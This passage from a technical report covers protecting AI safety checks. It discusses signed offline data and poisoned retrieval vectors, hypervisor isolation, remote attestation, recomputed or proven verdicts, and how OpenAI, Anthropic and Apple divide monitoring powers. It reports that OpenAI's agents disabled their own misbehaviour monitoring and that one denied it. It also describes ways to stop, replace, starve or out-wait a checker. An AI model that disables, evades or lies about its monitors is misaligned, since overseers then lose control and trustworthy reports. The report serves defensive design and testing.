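One of the two ways to close the gap is for the device to compute all the vectors itself and discard the publisher's. With MiniLM, this took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for the whole collection, or 42 seconds with 8-bit arithmetic.

The other method suits compressed databases, which round each vector to a limited set of codes. The device computes and rounds the vector itself, then requires the stored codes to match its own. It accepts a neighbouring code only where its own value is so close to a rounding boundary that tiny differences between processors could change the rounded result. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own, so the publisher has no influence over them. This method accepted every honestly computed vector in samples from three platforms. Overwriting alone would also stop the attack, but it wouldn't reveal that someone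 had tampered with the data.

Both methods recompute every vector, which competes with the assistant for the processor. Verifying eight passages a second slowed the language model's output by 23% to 31%, and recomputing at full speed slowed it by 64% to 74%. The ship's computer should do this work in port, before it activates the pack.

Both studies were written by employees of securagen.ai, which sells software in this field and funded the later study. The employees have released their code and data, so others can check the results. The tests covered two embedding models and only English text, so an operator with other manuals should measure the margins again.

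### How stale the data gets

If a publisher sends updates at intervals of *T* and a new entry can appear at any moment, the entry waits *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. With weekly updates, a newly reported package reaches a connected laptop's blocklist after 3.5 days on average. If each update reaches the laptop with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average becomes

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

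For weekly updates that succeed 90% of the time, this gives 4.3 days.

The ship gets new data only at its next transfer. If the office publishes a pack each week and the ship loads the latest one every 40 days, a new entry takes an average of 3.5 days to be published in a pack and another 20 days to reach the ship.

| Device (illustrative) | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with hourly updates | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
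| Laptop with weekly updates | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Ship that loads the latest weekly pack every 40 days | 23.5 days | 47 days |

The expected harm is the average wait multiplied by the rate of harmful actions. If the company's agents would install a certain malicious package twice a day, weekly updates allow about seven installations after someone has reported it. Hourly updates allow an average of 0.04, or one installation for every 24 such packages. Neither figure includes installations made before anyone notices the package is malicious, which faster updates don't prevent.

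### Sending the data or asking the server

Instead of being sent data in advance, the device can ask a server each time. This makes the answer as current as the server's own data, but it requires a connection, adds a round trip and shows the server what the device is doing. If the server signs only "no reports against this package", an attacker can also record that reply and replay it later. To prevent this, the request should contain a random number, which the server includes in its signed reply.

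Whether storing a list on each laptop uses less data than querying a remote service depends on how the publisher sends updates. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops. Sending each one a full 2-megabyte list every day takes 10 gigabytes. If each laptop instead sends 50 one-kilobyte queries a day, the total is 250 megabytes. Sending only the day's changes to the list, at 20 kilobytes per laptop, takes 100 megabytes, and the laptops can still use the list when they are offline, such as on a train.

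Maps and manuals are therefore best sent in advance, like the browsers' lists of revoked certificates, while a query suits an unfamiliar package.

Withdrawals should go out through a faster channel than other updates because they are short and urgent. The office could keep publishing full packs weekly and send a signed notice of a few hundred bytes whenever it withdraws a procedure. The ship could receive these notices at sea if it had a one-way satellite feed. On days when nothing has changed, the office should still send a signed message with the number of the latest pack. If several days then passed without a message, the crew would know that the feed had failed or that someone was blocking it.

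### Testing with old, expired, altered and poisoned data

Even specialists get these checks wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in TUF's own Go-language implementation, which did not properly check for rollback, so an attacker could make devices install older software. A tester should therefore give the device each kind of bad data, signed with test keys when the attack requires a valid signature.

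| Test data | What the tester should see |
|---|---|
| A pack older than the installed one | The device refuses it, also after a restart or a restored backup |
| A pack newer than the installed one but not the latest | The device accepts it until it expires, so the loading procedure has to catch it |
| An expired pack, with the clock correct and then set back a year | The device refuses it both times, or asks someone to confirm the date |
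| A valid pack, with the clock set a year ahead | The device keeps its old data and reports a possible clock fault |
| A pack with one changed digit in a pump limit | The hash check fails |
| A pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | The signature check fails |
| A genuine pack for another ship's equipment | The compatibility check fails |
| A harmless passage with another passage's vector | The device reports the mismatch and uses its own vector |
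| A power cut while the device is switching packs | The device restarts with one complete pack, old or new |

Poisoned data needs a different test, because a validly signed pack with a false pump limit should pass all the device's checks. Before signing a pack, the office can have someone insert false limits, remove warnings and reword procedures in a draft, then count how many of these errors the reviewers find. If the reviewers find all 30 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as about 10% under the 3/*n* rule. The planted errors must be removed before anyone signs the pack, and comparing it with a clean copy made beforehand is a safer way to confirm this than relying on a reviewer's memory.

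## Protecting the verification logic and proving that it ran

Even with genuine reference data, a safety check is of little use if the local system can edit, stop or bypass it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system that monitors them for misbehaviour (Rao, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, 2026). A designer therefore has to protect the verification logic from the local system and give people elsewhere evidence that it is still in place and running.

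### Degrees of separation

The table lists five places to run a check, ordered from the weakest separation to the strongest. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a *hypervisor* is the software that divides a real computer among several virtual machines.

| Where the check runs | What the local system needs to defeat it | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
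| Another process, same user account | An ordinary command that stops the process or edits its files | Catching a coding agent's honest mistakes |
| Another user account | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the operating system | A coding agent on a company laptop |
| Outside the virtual machine that holds the local system | A flaw in the hypervisor | A coding agent that runs unfamiliar code |
| Separate hardware | A flaw in the connection between the two, or physical access | A robot's brake controller |
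| Across the network | A break-in at the server | Protecting a shared repository |

Running the check under a separate account adds almost no overhead, but it gives no protection if the developer lets the agent run administrator commands without a password. Separate hardware adds weight, cost and power consumption. Running the check on a remote machine protects the logic best, but the enforcement point on the device still has to be out of the local system's reach.

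The designer also has to separate the agent from everything the check depends on, including its settings, signing key, log and updater. Using a separate account to stop the agent from editing the checker is not enough if the agent can still uninstall it.

### A hypervisor on a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used a hypervisor to split one AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip into two virtual machines. One ran a neural network under Linux, and they treated everything in that machine as untrustworthy. The other ran a safety monitor and a simpler backup controller, following the Simplex principle. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

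The pendulum was a rod that a motor had to keep balanced upright on a rotating arm. The network's side had three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and the safe side had one core and 256 megabytes. Every sensor reading and motor command passed through the safe side. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index,

*x*ᵀ*Px*

where *x* contains the angles and speeds of the rod and arm, and *P* is a matrix chosen so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. If the index reached 1, the backup took over, and it handed control back once the index fell below 0.1. The gap between the two values prevented rapid switching. When someone pushed the rod hard and the network made things worse, the backup steadied it.

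Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. Sending the readings to the network and getting its command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, just within the four-millisecond control cycle. By the 3/*n* rule, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.03%, which at 250 cycles a second would mean an average of one late command about every 13 seconds. The design can tolerate this because the monitor checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch to the backup if none has.

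The monitor checked the pendulum's current state, not the state that the next command would produce, so one bad command could in principle have pushed the rod beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests.

On the rover, the safe side controlled the motors and a lidar, while the network's side had the camera and the internet connection. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side ordered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between lidar readings. A message's round trip between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials, so isolation added very little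 delay.

In a simulated attack, an outside computer doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The safe side reduced the commanded speeds near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The test shows that the monitor can handle bad commands, but it doesn't test the isolation, because nobody attacked the hypervisor or tried to break out of the virtual machine. Three of the researchers own shares in the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent attack would be more convincing.

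The design took considerable work. The team had to divide the rover's network and USB ports between the two sides, which made testing and debugging harder. The safe side also needed two of the four cores. Because both sides share a chip, a hardware fault could disable the neural network and its backup together.

### Who does what in attestation

A remote verifier can't see whether the check is still in place. Asking the local system isn't enough, because the answer would come from the software under suspicion. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents denied having weakened the monitoring.

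With attestation, a protected part of the device measures the software and signs the result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in the table. The last column applies them to a laptop whose coding agent tries to submit code to the company's shared repository.

| Role | Task | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The laptop |
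| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of its security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good values, such as hashes | The supplier of the checking program |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a signed result | The employer's attestation server |
| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for appraising evidence | The employer's security team |
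| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The repository's server |
| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for using results | The team that runs the repository |

The verifier in this table assesses a device's software, so this report calls it an *attestation verifier* to distinguish it from a remote verifier, which assesses actions. One server can do both jobs. The two policies are separate because a result that is good enough for reading code may not be good enough for publishing it. Which organisation should own each policy is a governance question.

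The measurements form a chain. When the laptop starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system, which can measure the checking program. Each layer measures the next before starting it, and no layer can change what an earlier one recorded about it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the attestation verifier has to trust the manufacturer that this code is sound.

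The component that measures and signs also needs isolation. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from ordinary process isolation, to a protected area of the processor, to special hardware that resists someone opening the chip or disturbing its power supply. They note that on a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker, the only real isolation may be its sturdy case.

### One exchange with a nonce

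A *nonce* is an unpredictable number for a single use, which prevents a device from sending old evidence again. When the coding agent wants to submit code, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The laptop asks the repository's server to accept the code.
2. The server gets a nonce from the attestation verifier and passes it to the laptop.
3. The laptop's measuring component signs the software hashes together with the nonce, using a key that the agent can't read.
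4. The server forwards this evidence to the attestation verifier.
5. The attestation verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the reference values.
6. It returns a signed result, and the server applies its own policy to decide whether to accept the code.

The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to limit their age. If the laptop can be trusted to report how long it held a measurement before signing it, the measurement is no older than

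(*t*_appraised − *t*_nonce) + (*t*_signed − *t*_measured)

Suppose the laptop measured the checking program when it started at 8:00 and signed the evidence at 14:00, and the appraisal finished two seconds after the attestation verifier issued the nonce. The measurement could then be six hours and two seconds old. If the agent had stopped the checker at noon, the laptop would still pass. The policy should therefore limit the age of both the measurement and the signature, and the evidence should show whether the checker is still running.

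### Carrying a result or asking each time

In the exchange above, the relying party consults the attestation verifier for every request. Birkholz and colleagues call this the *background-check model* because it resembles an employer checking a job applicant's claims. In their *passport model*, the device first sends its evidence to the attestation verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties until the result expires.

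Only the passport model keeps working without a link to the attestation verifier, and only until the result expires. If the attestation server fails at lunchtime, a laptop with an eight-hour result can keep using the repository. With background checks, every submission would stop. As with a long lease, the drawback is that a result issued at 9:00 doesn't reflect a change to the checker at 10:00.

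On the ship, the office could issue a result valid for 60 days before departure, and the engine's control system could require it before accepting settings from the maintenance assistant. But if someone altered the assistant's checking program on the second day, the control system would still accept the result for another 58 days.

The ship can avoid this by putting the attestation verifier and the relying party on the same machine, which Birkholz and colleagues allow. The control system would store the known-good hashes, send the assistant's computer a fresh nonce before each setting and appraise the answer itself, all without a link to shore. The hashes would date from the last visit to port, which matters little if nobody updates the checking program at sea.

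Attestation can also trigger a recovery. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog in protected hardware that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the device is healthy. They intend it to counter ransomware that blocks restarts. A delivery robot could use such a watchdog to recover when its checker has been disabled, but the watchdog must not restart the robot in the middle of a road.

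### Local and remote attestation of GPUs

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA offers several ways to attest its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services that support these methods. The first stores signed reference values, the second compares a GPU's evidence with those values, and the third reports whether the certificate behind the reference values is still valid. The customer can choose where the comparison takes place.

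| Option | Where the comparison runs | Source of reference values and certificate status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA's cloud |
| Local | The customer's machine | NVIDIA's cloud |
| Customer-managed | The customer's premises | Copies on the customer's premises |

NVIDIA calls its remote option the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. NVIDIA has an interest in its own service, but there is also a sound reason to prefer a remote verifier. An attacker who controls a machine may also be able to alter a verifier that runs on it. NVIDIA also discourages customers from running the local verifier as a standalone tool in production and directs them to its software kit instead.

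NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that collects and compares evidence on the machine but still gets reference values and certificate status from the cloud. Intel, whose attestation service can use this verifier, likewise says that it replaces the live verification call but still relies on NVIDIA for this data. A local comparison can therefore stop if the link fails.

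NVIDIA's software kit can read reference values from files, but the machine still needs the certificate's status. If it can't get this, the designer must choose between failing open and failing closed, as browser makers did when checking for revoked certificates. For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers on-premises copies of both kinds of data, but only by agreement with the company. In all three options, NVIDIA supplies the values that define a good GPU.

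A GPU's attestation also covers only part of the system. Intel explains that trust in the GPU depends on a protected environment on the main processor, which manages the data going to and from the GPU. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about both the GPU and that environment.

In the running examples, GPU attestation fits the employer's policy server better than the laptop, because a large checking model would run on the server. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a device with sensitive evidence can ask a verifier to attest itself first. The laptop could do this before sending the server a summary of a developer's work.

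### What attestation leaves unproven

Attestation shows which software a device loaded, but not that the software makes good decisions. If the approved checking program has a bug that lets an agent delete the wrong folder, every laptop running it still passes attestation. Attestation also doesn't show that the program's inputs were accurate. A robot with approved software and a dirty camera passes, and so does a ship's assistant that loaded a false pump limit with a valid signature, unless the attestation verifier has information showing that the data is wrong.

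A good result also doesn't show that every action goes through the check, since the driving software may have another path to the motors. A company may still refuse a device with a good result. Birkholz and colleagues point out that it may want only its own laptops on its network, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A tampered laptop could also pass the nonce to a healthy one and return that machine's evidence as its own. The attestation verifier therefore has to know which device signed the evidence, and the relying party has to confirm that it is talking to that device.

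To connect attestation with individual actions, the checking program can create a signing key pair when it starts and include the public key in the attested evidence. It then signs each verdict together with a hash of the action, the version of the reference data and a sequence number. The enforcement point accepts only verdicts with this signature, and a missing number reveals a gap in the record. The signature shows that the attested program issued the verdict, provided that nobody has taken over the program or stolen its key since it started. Checking that the verdict is correct requires repeating the calculation or proving that it was done correctly.

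### Recomputing the verdict

The simplest proof is for the remote verifier to run the same verification logic on the same evidence and compare the verdicts. Repeating every check doubles the computation and requires sending all the evidence across the network. For example, a robot that makes ten checks a second, each on one megabyte of evidence, would send 36 gigabytes an hour. Repeating only a random 1% of the checks would reduce that to 360 megabytes an hour.

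If the remote verifier rechecks a share *p* of the verdicts, chosen at random, and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 2%, a device that falsifies 100 verdicts has an 87% chance of being caught, but one that falsifies a single verdict has only a 2% chance. Random rechecking therefore works well for catching a faulty or replaced checker, which makes many errors. Rare, serious actions, such as sending out customer records, need a recheck every time.

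Recomputing locally takes processing power from the system it protects, as it did from the assistant on the Raspberry Pi.

Exact comparison works for fixed rules, because a blocklist gives the same answer on any machine. Neural network outputs are harder to compare because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add in different orders, and the same GPU may change the order when it handles a larger *batch* (a group of requests processed together). A laptop and a server can therefore calculate slightly different risk scores even if neither has been tampered with.

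Small differences in the score matter most near a threshold. If the limit is 0.5, scores of 0.49999 and 0.50001 lead to opposite verdicts. A checking model that writes out its reasoning is affected more, because one different word early on can change all the text that follows. The remote verifier can accept small differences in the score, but an attacker can then hide a change within that tolerance, as the offline retrieval study found with altered vectors. It is safer to fix the model version, processor type, batch size and order of calculation, or to use whole-number arithmetic, which gives identical results on different machines. The remote verifier can send the few remaining borderline cases to a person.

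### Proving the calculation instead

With a zero-knowledge proof, like the one for age checks, the remote verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation or see the private evidence. Akgul and colleagues apply this to their Wi-Fi sensing system. The device first commits to the sensor data by publishing a hash of it. The proof then shows that a version of the registered model with simplified arithmetic produced the logged action and confidence score from that data. The public part of the proof includes the model's version and the confidence threshold below which the system declines to decide, so a device that secretly lowered the threshold couldn't produce a valid proof.

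Akgul and colleagues (2025) describe the overhead of proving as modest and verification as fast. Their claim concerns a specialised sensing system and needs independent confirmation before a designer relies on it elsewhere. Proofs about neural networks generally take much more computation than running the network, and the amount grows with the size of the model. If proving a check took 1,000 times as long as running it (an illustrative ratio), a 40-millisecond check would need 40 seconds of proving, which is far too long for a robot at the kerb.

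Proofs share some of attestation's limits. A valid proof shows that the approved model produced a particular answer from particular data, but it is still valid even if the data came from a covered camera or the model is wrong.

### Keeping commitments and asking questions later

A remote verifier can also leave the evidence on the device and keep only a *commitment*, a short value that doesn't reveal the record but makes any later change to it detectable. For each action, the device computes a hash of the evidence, the verdict, the software version and a secret random number. The random number stops anyone from guessing a short command and testing the guess against the hash. The device sends the hash immediately and keeps the record. Later, the remote verifier selects some actions and requests their records. It checks that each record matches its hash, then recomputes the verdict or requests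 a proof.

The device can combine a day's hashes into a single 32-byte value by hashing them in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one remains. The remote verifier stores only that value. To show that a particular record belongs to a day with 10,000 actions, the device sends the record and 14 other hashes, which total 448 bytes. The developer's private text stays on the laptop unless a challenge concerns it.

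The challenge has to be unpredictable, and the device must commit before it learns which actions the remote verifier will pick. Failure to produce a record must count as failing the challenge, because otherwise a dishonest device could claim that its disk had lost the evidence. The device therefore needs enough storage to keep the evidence until the challenge period ends.

A commitment prevents later changes to a record, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start. To expose omissions, the enforcement point should keep its own count of released actions. If the laptop's enforcement point released 10,000 actions and the commitments cover 9,990, ten actions went unrecorded.

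The ship can't send commitments to the office while it is at sea. Hashes that the assistant's computer handed over only in port would prove little, because someone could have rewritten the whole log the day before. A small separate recorder on board can store the hashes during the voyage instead, if it accepts new entries but has no command for deleting old ones. When the ship arrives, the office compares the recorder's hashes with the log. A bad setting may have damaged a pump by then, so this scheme complements the local limit on settings but can't replace it.

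### Stopping, replacing and starving the checker

The tester should run most of these tests with harmless actions from the local system's account, because a test from an administrator's account shows only what an administrator can do.

| Test | What the tester should see |
|---|---|
| Stop the checker while an action is waiting | The attempt fails, or the action stays on hold |
| Stop the checker just after a successful attestation | The enforcement point releases nothing more, although the result is still valid |
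| Replace the checker with a copy that has one changed threshold | The hash doesn't match, and the relying party withdraws access |
| Install an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw | The attestation verifier rejects it as out of date |
| Send yesterday's evidence, or evidence from another laptop | The nonce or the device's identity doesn't match |
| Keep every processor core busy and fill the memory | Verdicts arrive on time, or the enforcement point treats them as missing |
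| Fill the disk that stores the records | Actions that need a record stop, and the device reports the fault |
| Send a command straight to the motor or the file system | The command has no effect |

The tester may need administrator rights to replace the checker. If so, they should run the test twice, once without those rights to test the isolation, and once with them to see whether attestation detects a change that isolation failed to prevent.

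The tester should pay particular attention to starving the checker because an agent can do it by accident, for example by compiling a large program. The tester should record the checker's slowest replies during the overload and compare them with the latency budget. Reserving a processor core and some memory for the checker helps, as on the pendulum's safe side. On the robot, the tester should also withhold the attestation results until the watchdog acts, and confirm that a robot halfway across a test road reaches the far side before it restarts.

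## Deciding who sets the rules and who sees the results

Attestation can show that a laptop is running the approved checking program, but somebody has to approve the program first. Somebody also has to decide what the program forbids, who may read the commands it examined, and what happens to a developer whose agent keeps triggering it. A company that buys a ready-made check may leave all these decisions to the vendor without noticing that they are separate.

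### Five powers over a check

Control over a check consists of five powers, and a different party can hold each one:

1. *Writing the rules*: deciding what the check should stop.
2. *Changing the reference data*: adding a package to the blocklist or a street to the map of forbidden zones.
3. *Running the check*: operating the machine, or employing the person, that reaches the verdict.
4. *Seeing the evidence*: reading the commands, images or conversations behind a verdict.
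5. *Acting on the verdict*: deciding what follows from it, from blocking one action to closing an account.

The table gives a plausible division for the running examples.

| Power | Delivery robot | Coding agent | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The city for speed limits, the robot company for the rest | The employer's security team | The engineering office |
| Changing the reference data | The company's map team, using police notices | The security engineer on duty | The office, using the manufacturers' figures |
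| Running the check | The robot and the control room | The laptop and the policy server | The ship's computer |
| Seeing the evidence | Control-room staff, and investigators after a crash | The developer, and a security engineer for escalated actions | The crew at sea, the office in port |
| Acting on the verdict | The company, or the city if it withdraws a permit | The security team | The chief engineer |

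Some powers are dangerous when one party holds them together. For example, a party that can both change a blocklist and see which devices match it can add any document and learn who has a copy. Dividing these powers between parties prevents this, but it slows decisions and can leave responsibility as unclear as it was between the operator and the handler in the Rotterdam plan.

### Provider, operator, user and public authority

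The AI provider, the company that supplies the model, can see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose an attacker has stolen login keys from ten companies and makes three suspicious requests with each. If it takes ten such requests to trigger an alarm, no company's own monitor would trigger it, but the provider would count thirty requests. But to count them, the provider has to examine the private work of all its customers. It can reduce the intrusion by having software examine the content and keeping its staff from seeing it. The provider would still be judging how often people misuse its own product, so an outsider should be able to audit the totals.

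The operator, here the company that runs the system, knows the context in which it is used. For example, an employer knows when a developer who asks about breaking into a server is a penetration tester with a signed contract. The operator is also likely to bear the losses when something goes wrong. But false alarms interrupt its work every day and accidents are rare, so it will be tempted to loosen a check that slows the work. Liability counteracts this only if the operator expects to be caught and can pay the damages. A simple precaution is to let the operator tighten a rule alone but require someone outside the project to approve any loosening.

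Users have the best claim to decide what leaves their own devices, and they notice wrong verdicts first. But the user is sometimes the person the check is meant to stop, such as a teenager facing an age check. Users can still keep some control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users can set Custom Rules, alongside a separate check before the agent acts. In any product, a user's rules can safely add restrictions, but they should be able to remove only restrictions that protect the user alone.

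A public authority answers to people who are neither customers nor users, such as the pedestrians on a delivery robot's route. It can also compel disclosure, as California's regulator did after the blackout when it required Waymo to report how many cars had stopped. Companies object that officials are too slow and too far away to maintain a blocklist, while civil-liberties groups worry that a government would use a safety check for surveillance. Both concerns are good reasons for the authority not to run the check or have routine access to the evidence. It can still set minimum rules, inspect the records of serious incidents and hear appeals.

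None of the four should be the only judge of a check meant to restrain it. For example, developers shouldn't control a rule that protects the company from them, and the company shouldn't have the final say on a rule that protects the public from it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews *Private Safety Processing*, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. It is relevant here because it divides the evidence and the authority between a provider and its customers. The AI model runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the system doesn't help decide what to run on a robot or a laptop.

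Under *zero data retention*, an arrangement for approved business customers, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The safety checks that worked under this arrangement used to judge each interaction alone, which misses some attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then uses a later conversation to ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions may be signs of a cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep going after someone tells them to stop.

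As OpenAI described it in August, the system works in five steps:

1. The customer sends a request, and the model answers it.
2. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
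5. OpenAI decides whether to take action. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal.

OpenAI makes one standing exception to zero data retention. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that a classifier flags as such and has people review them.

The promise concerns what people at OpenAI can see. The software that looks for patterns has to read unencrypted text at some point, no matter who holds the keys, so a customer has to trust the software and everyone who can change it. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, which summarizes a talk by the engineer who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

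The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published the technical white paper it had promised for September. OpenAI has since published the white paper, and by early November it was citing an appendix to it in its developer documentation. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

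According to the documentation, customers who want zero data retention with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage. The version with OpenAI-managed storage, now called Private Retention, keeps content in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to deny a particular customer zero data retention on a given model, and that customer's content then goes into those logs.

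Under a third arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". This is a substantial exception to the August announcement, which said that staff would not get access to flagged content. OpenAI itself decides when to use the exception, but it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. The notice protects honest customers from secret review, but it also warns a customer who is preparing an attack.

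A white paper can explain a design, but proving that the servers follow it takes attestation or an outside audit. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of companies test access to a companion product, Private Inference, which processes requests inside isolated hardware with verifiable access controls.

### What a category and a severity leave out

OpenAI can't tell from an alert labeled "cyber, high" whether the person behind it is a criminal or a penetration tester. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are attacking someone, and the software flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% are correct. A reviewer who could read the conversations would clear many of the false ones quickly. With only a category and a severity, OpenAI has to suspend honest customers, wait for the customers to investigate, or ignore alerts.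 The Indian Express noted that the August preview gave few details about false positives.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says that OpenAI wants the vendor to keep the alert and the customer to handle the investigation. In his view, zero data retention shifts the forensic work to the customer without reducing it. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information about the past.

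The arrangement suits a bank with a security department better than a firm of five people. If 40 alerts arrive a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all takes ten hours a day. An employee whose request caused an alert also depends on the employer to appeal, since the August announcement lets customers appeal but doesn't mention their staff.

### Anthropic's 30-day logs

Anthropic identified the same problem and first solved it by keeping the data. Starting with Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it required 30-day data retention even for business customers who were used to having none of their data kept. It judged retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company said it expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

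Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks across several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it misses the pattern. Some attackers use stolen company credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic says it did not keep the data for training.

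A small set of approved reviewers at Anthropic could read retained conversations. The Indian Express quotes the company's statement that each review session was recorded in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers could not suppress or modify. Such a log deters reviewers from reading conversations out of curiosity and helps to investigate abuse afterwards, but the content has still left the customer's control.

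Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. They would have had to change contracts and tell their clients that another party would hold their data. Some must also follow rules about who may see legal files or drug-safety reports, and their own staff were already cleared to see them.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send alerts directly to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff. Each option is voluntary, and Anthropic doesn't charge for it, although customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor until the new system was ready. The system was in beta by late November.

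| Arrangement | Where the content is | Which people can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |
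| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic | A small set of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days specifically and hasn't disclosed how long the new rolling window is. The length matters because an attacker can spread requests out. If the window is 30 days and an alarm needs three related requests, an attacker who sends one every 16 days never has more than two in the window. A longer window forces the attacker to go slower but keeps more private data available to search.

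The two companies now differ mainly over who receives the alert. OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity and can act on them. According to Anthropic's announcement, its alerts go to the customer, whose people "take it from there". Anthropic's arrangement reveals less about an honest customer, but if the person abusing the model works in the customer's security team, the alert may go straight to that person. The announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores a serious alert.

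Neither announcement says whether the software can link an attacker's requests across different companies. That ability is the best reason to give the provider any role, so a customer should ask about it before signing.

### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021, Apple announced a check that would run on its customers' phones and look for known images of child sexual abuse. Before a photo went to Apple's online storage, the phone would compute a *perceptual hash*, a fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. The phone would compare the hash with an encrypted list stored on the device and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, and Apple would report confirmed cases to a US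 child-protection organisation.

The phone's owner held none of the five powers, apart from owning the hardware that ran the check. Apple wrote the rules and acted on the verdict, and its reviewers saw the evidence. Child-protection organisations supplied the reference data. The owner could avoid the check only by not storing photos with Apple.

The reference data caused much of the controversy. Nobody could publish the images behind the list, and the encryption also hid the hashes, so users could not find out which images their phones were checking for. A government might add a picture of a protest banner to find the people who had shared it. Apple responded by including only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted. It also promised to ship the same list to all phones, publish a value that would let people confirm this, and refuse government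 requests to add other material.

The threshold of 30 matches protected against accidental matches. If each innocent photo had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, an account with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, and 30 independent ones would be practically impossible. But if someone put a false entry on the list, every copy of that picture would match it. The threshold would still protect a person with one such picture, but not someone with thirty. The two-jurisdiction rule and the human review were the safeguards against false entries.

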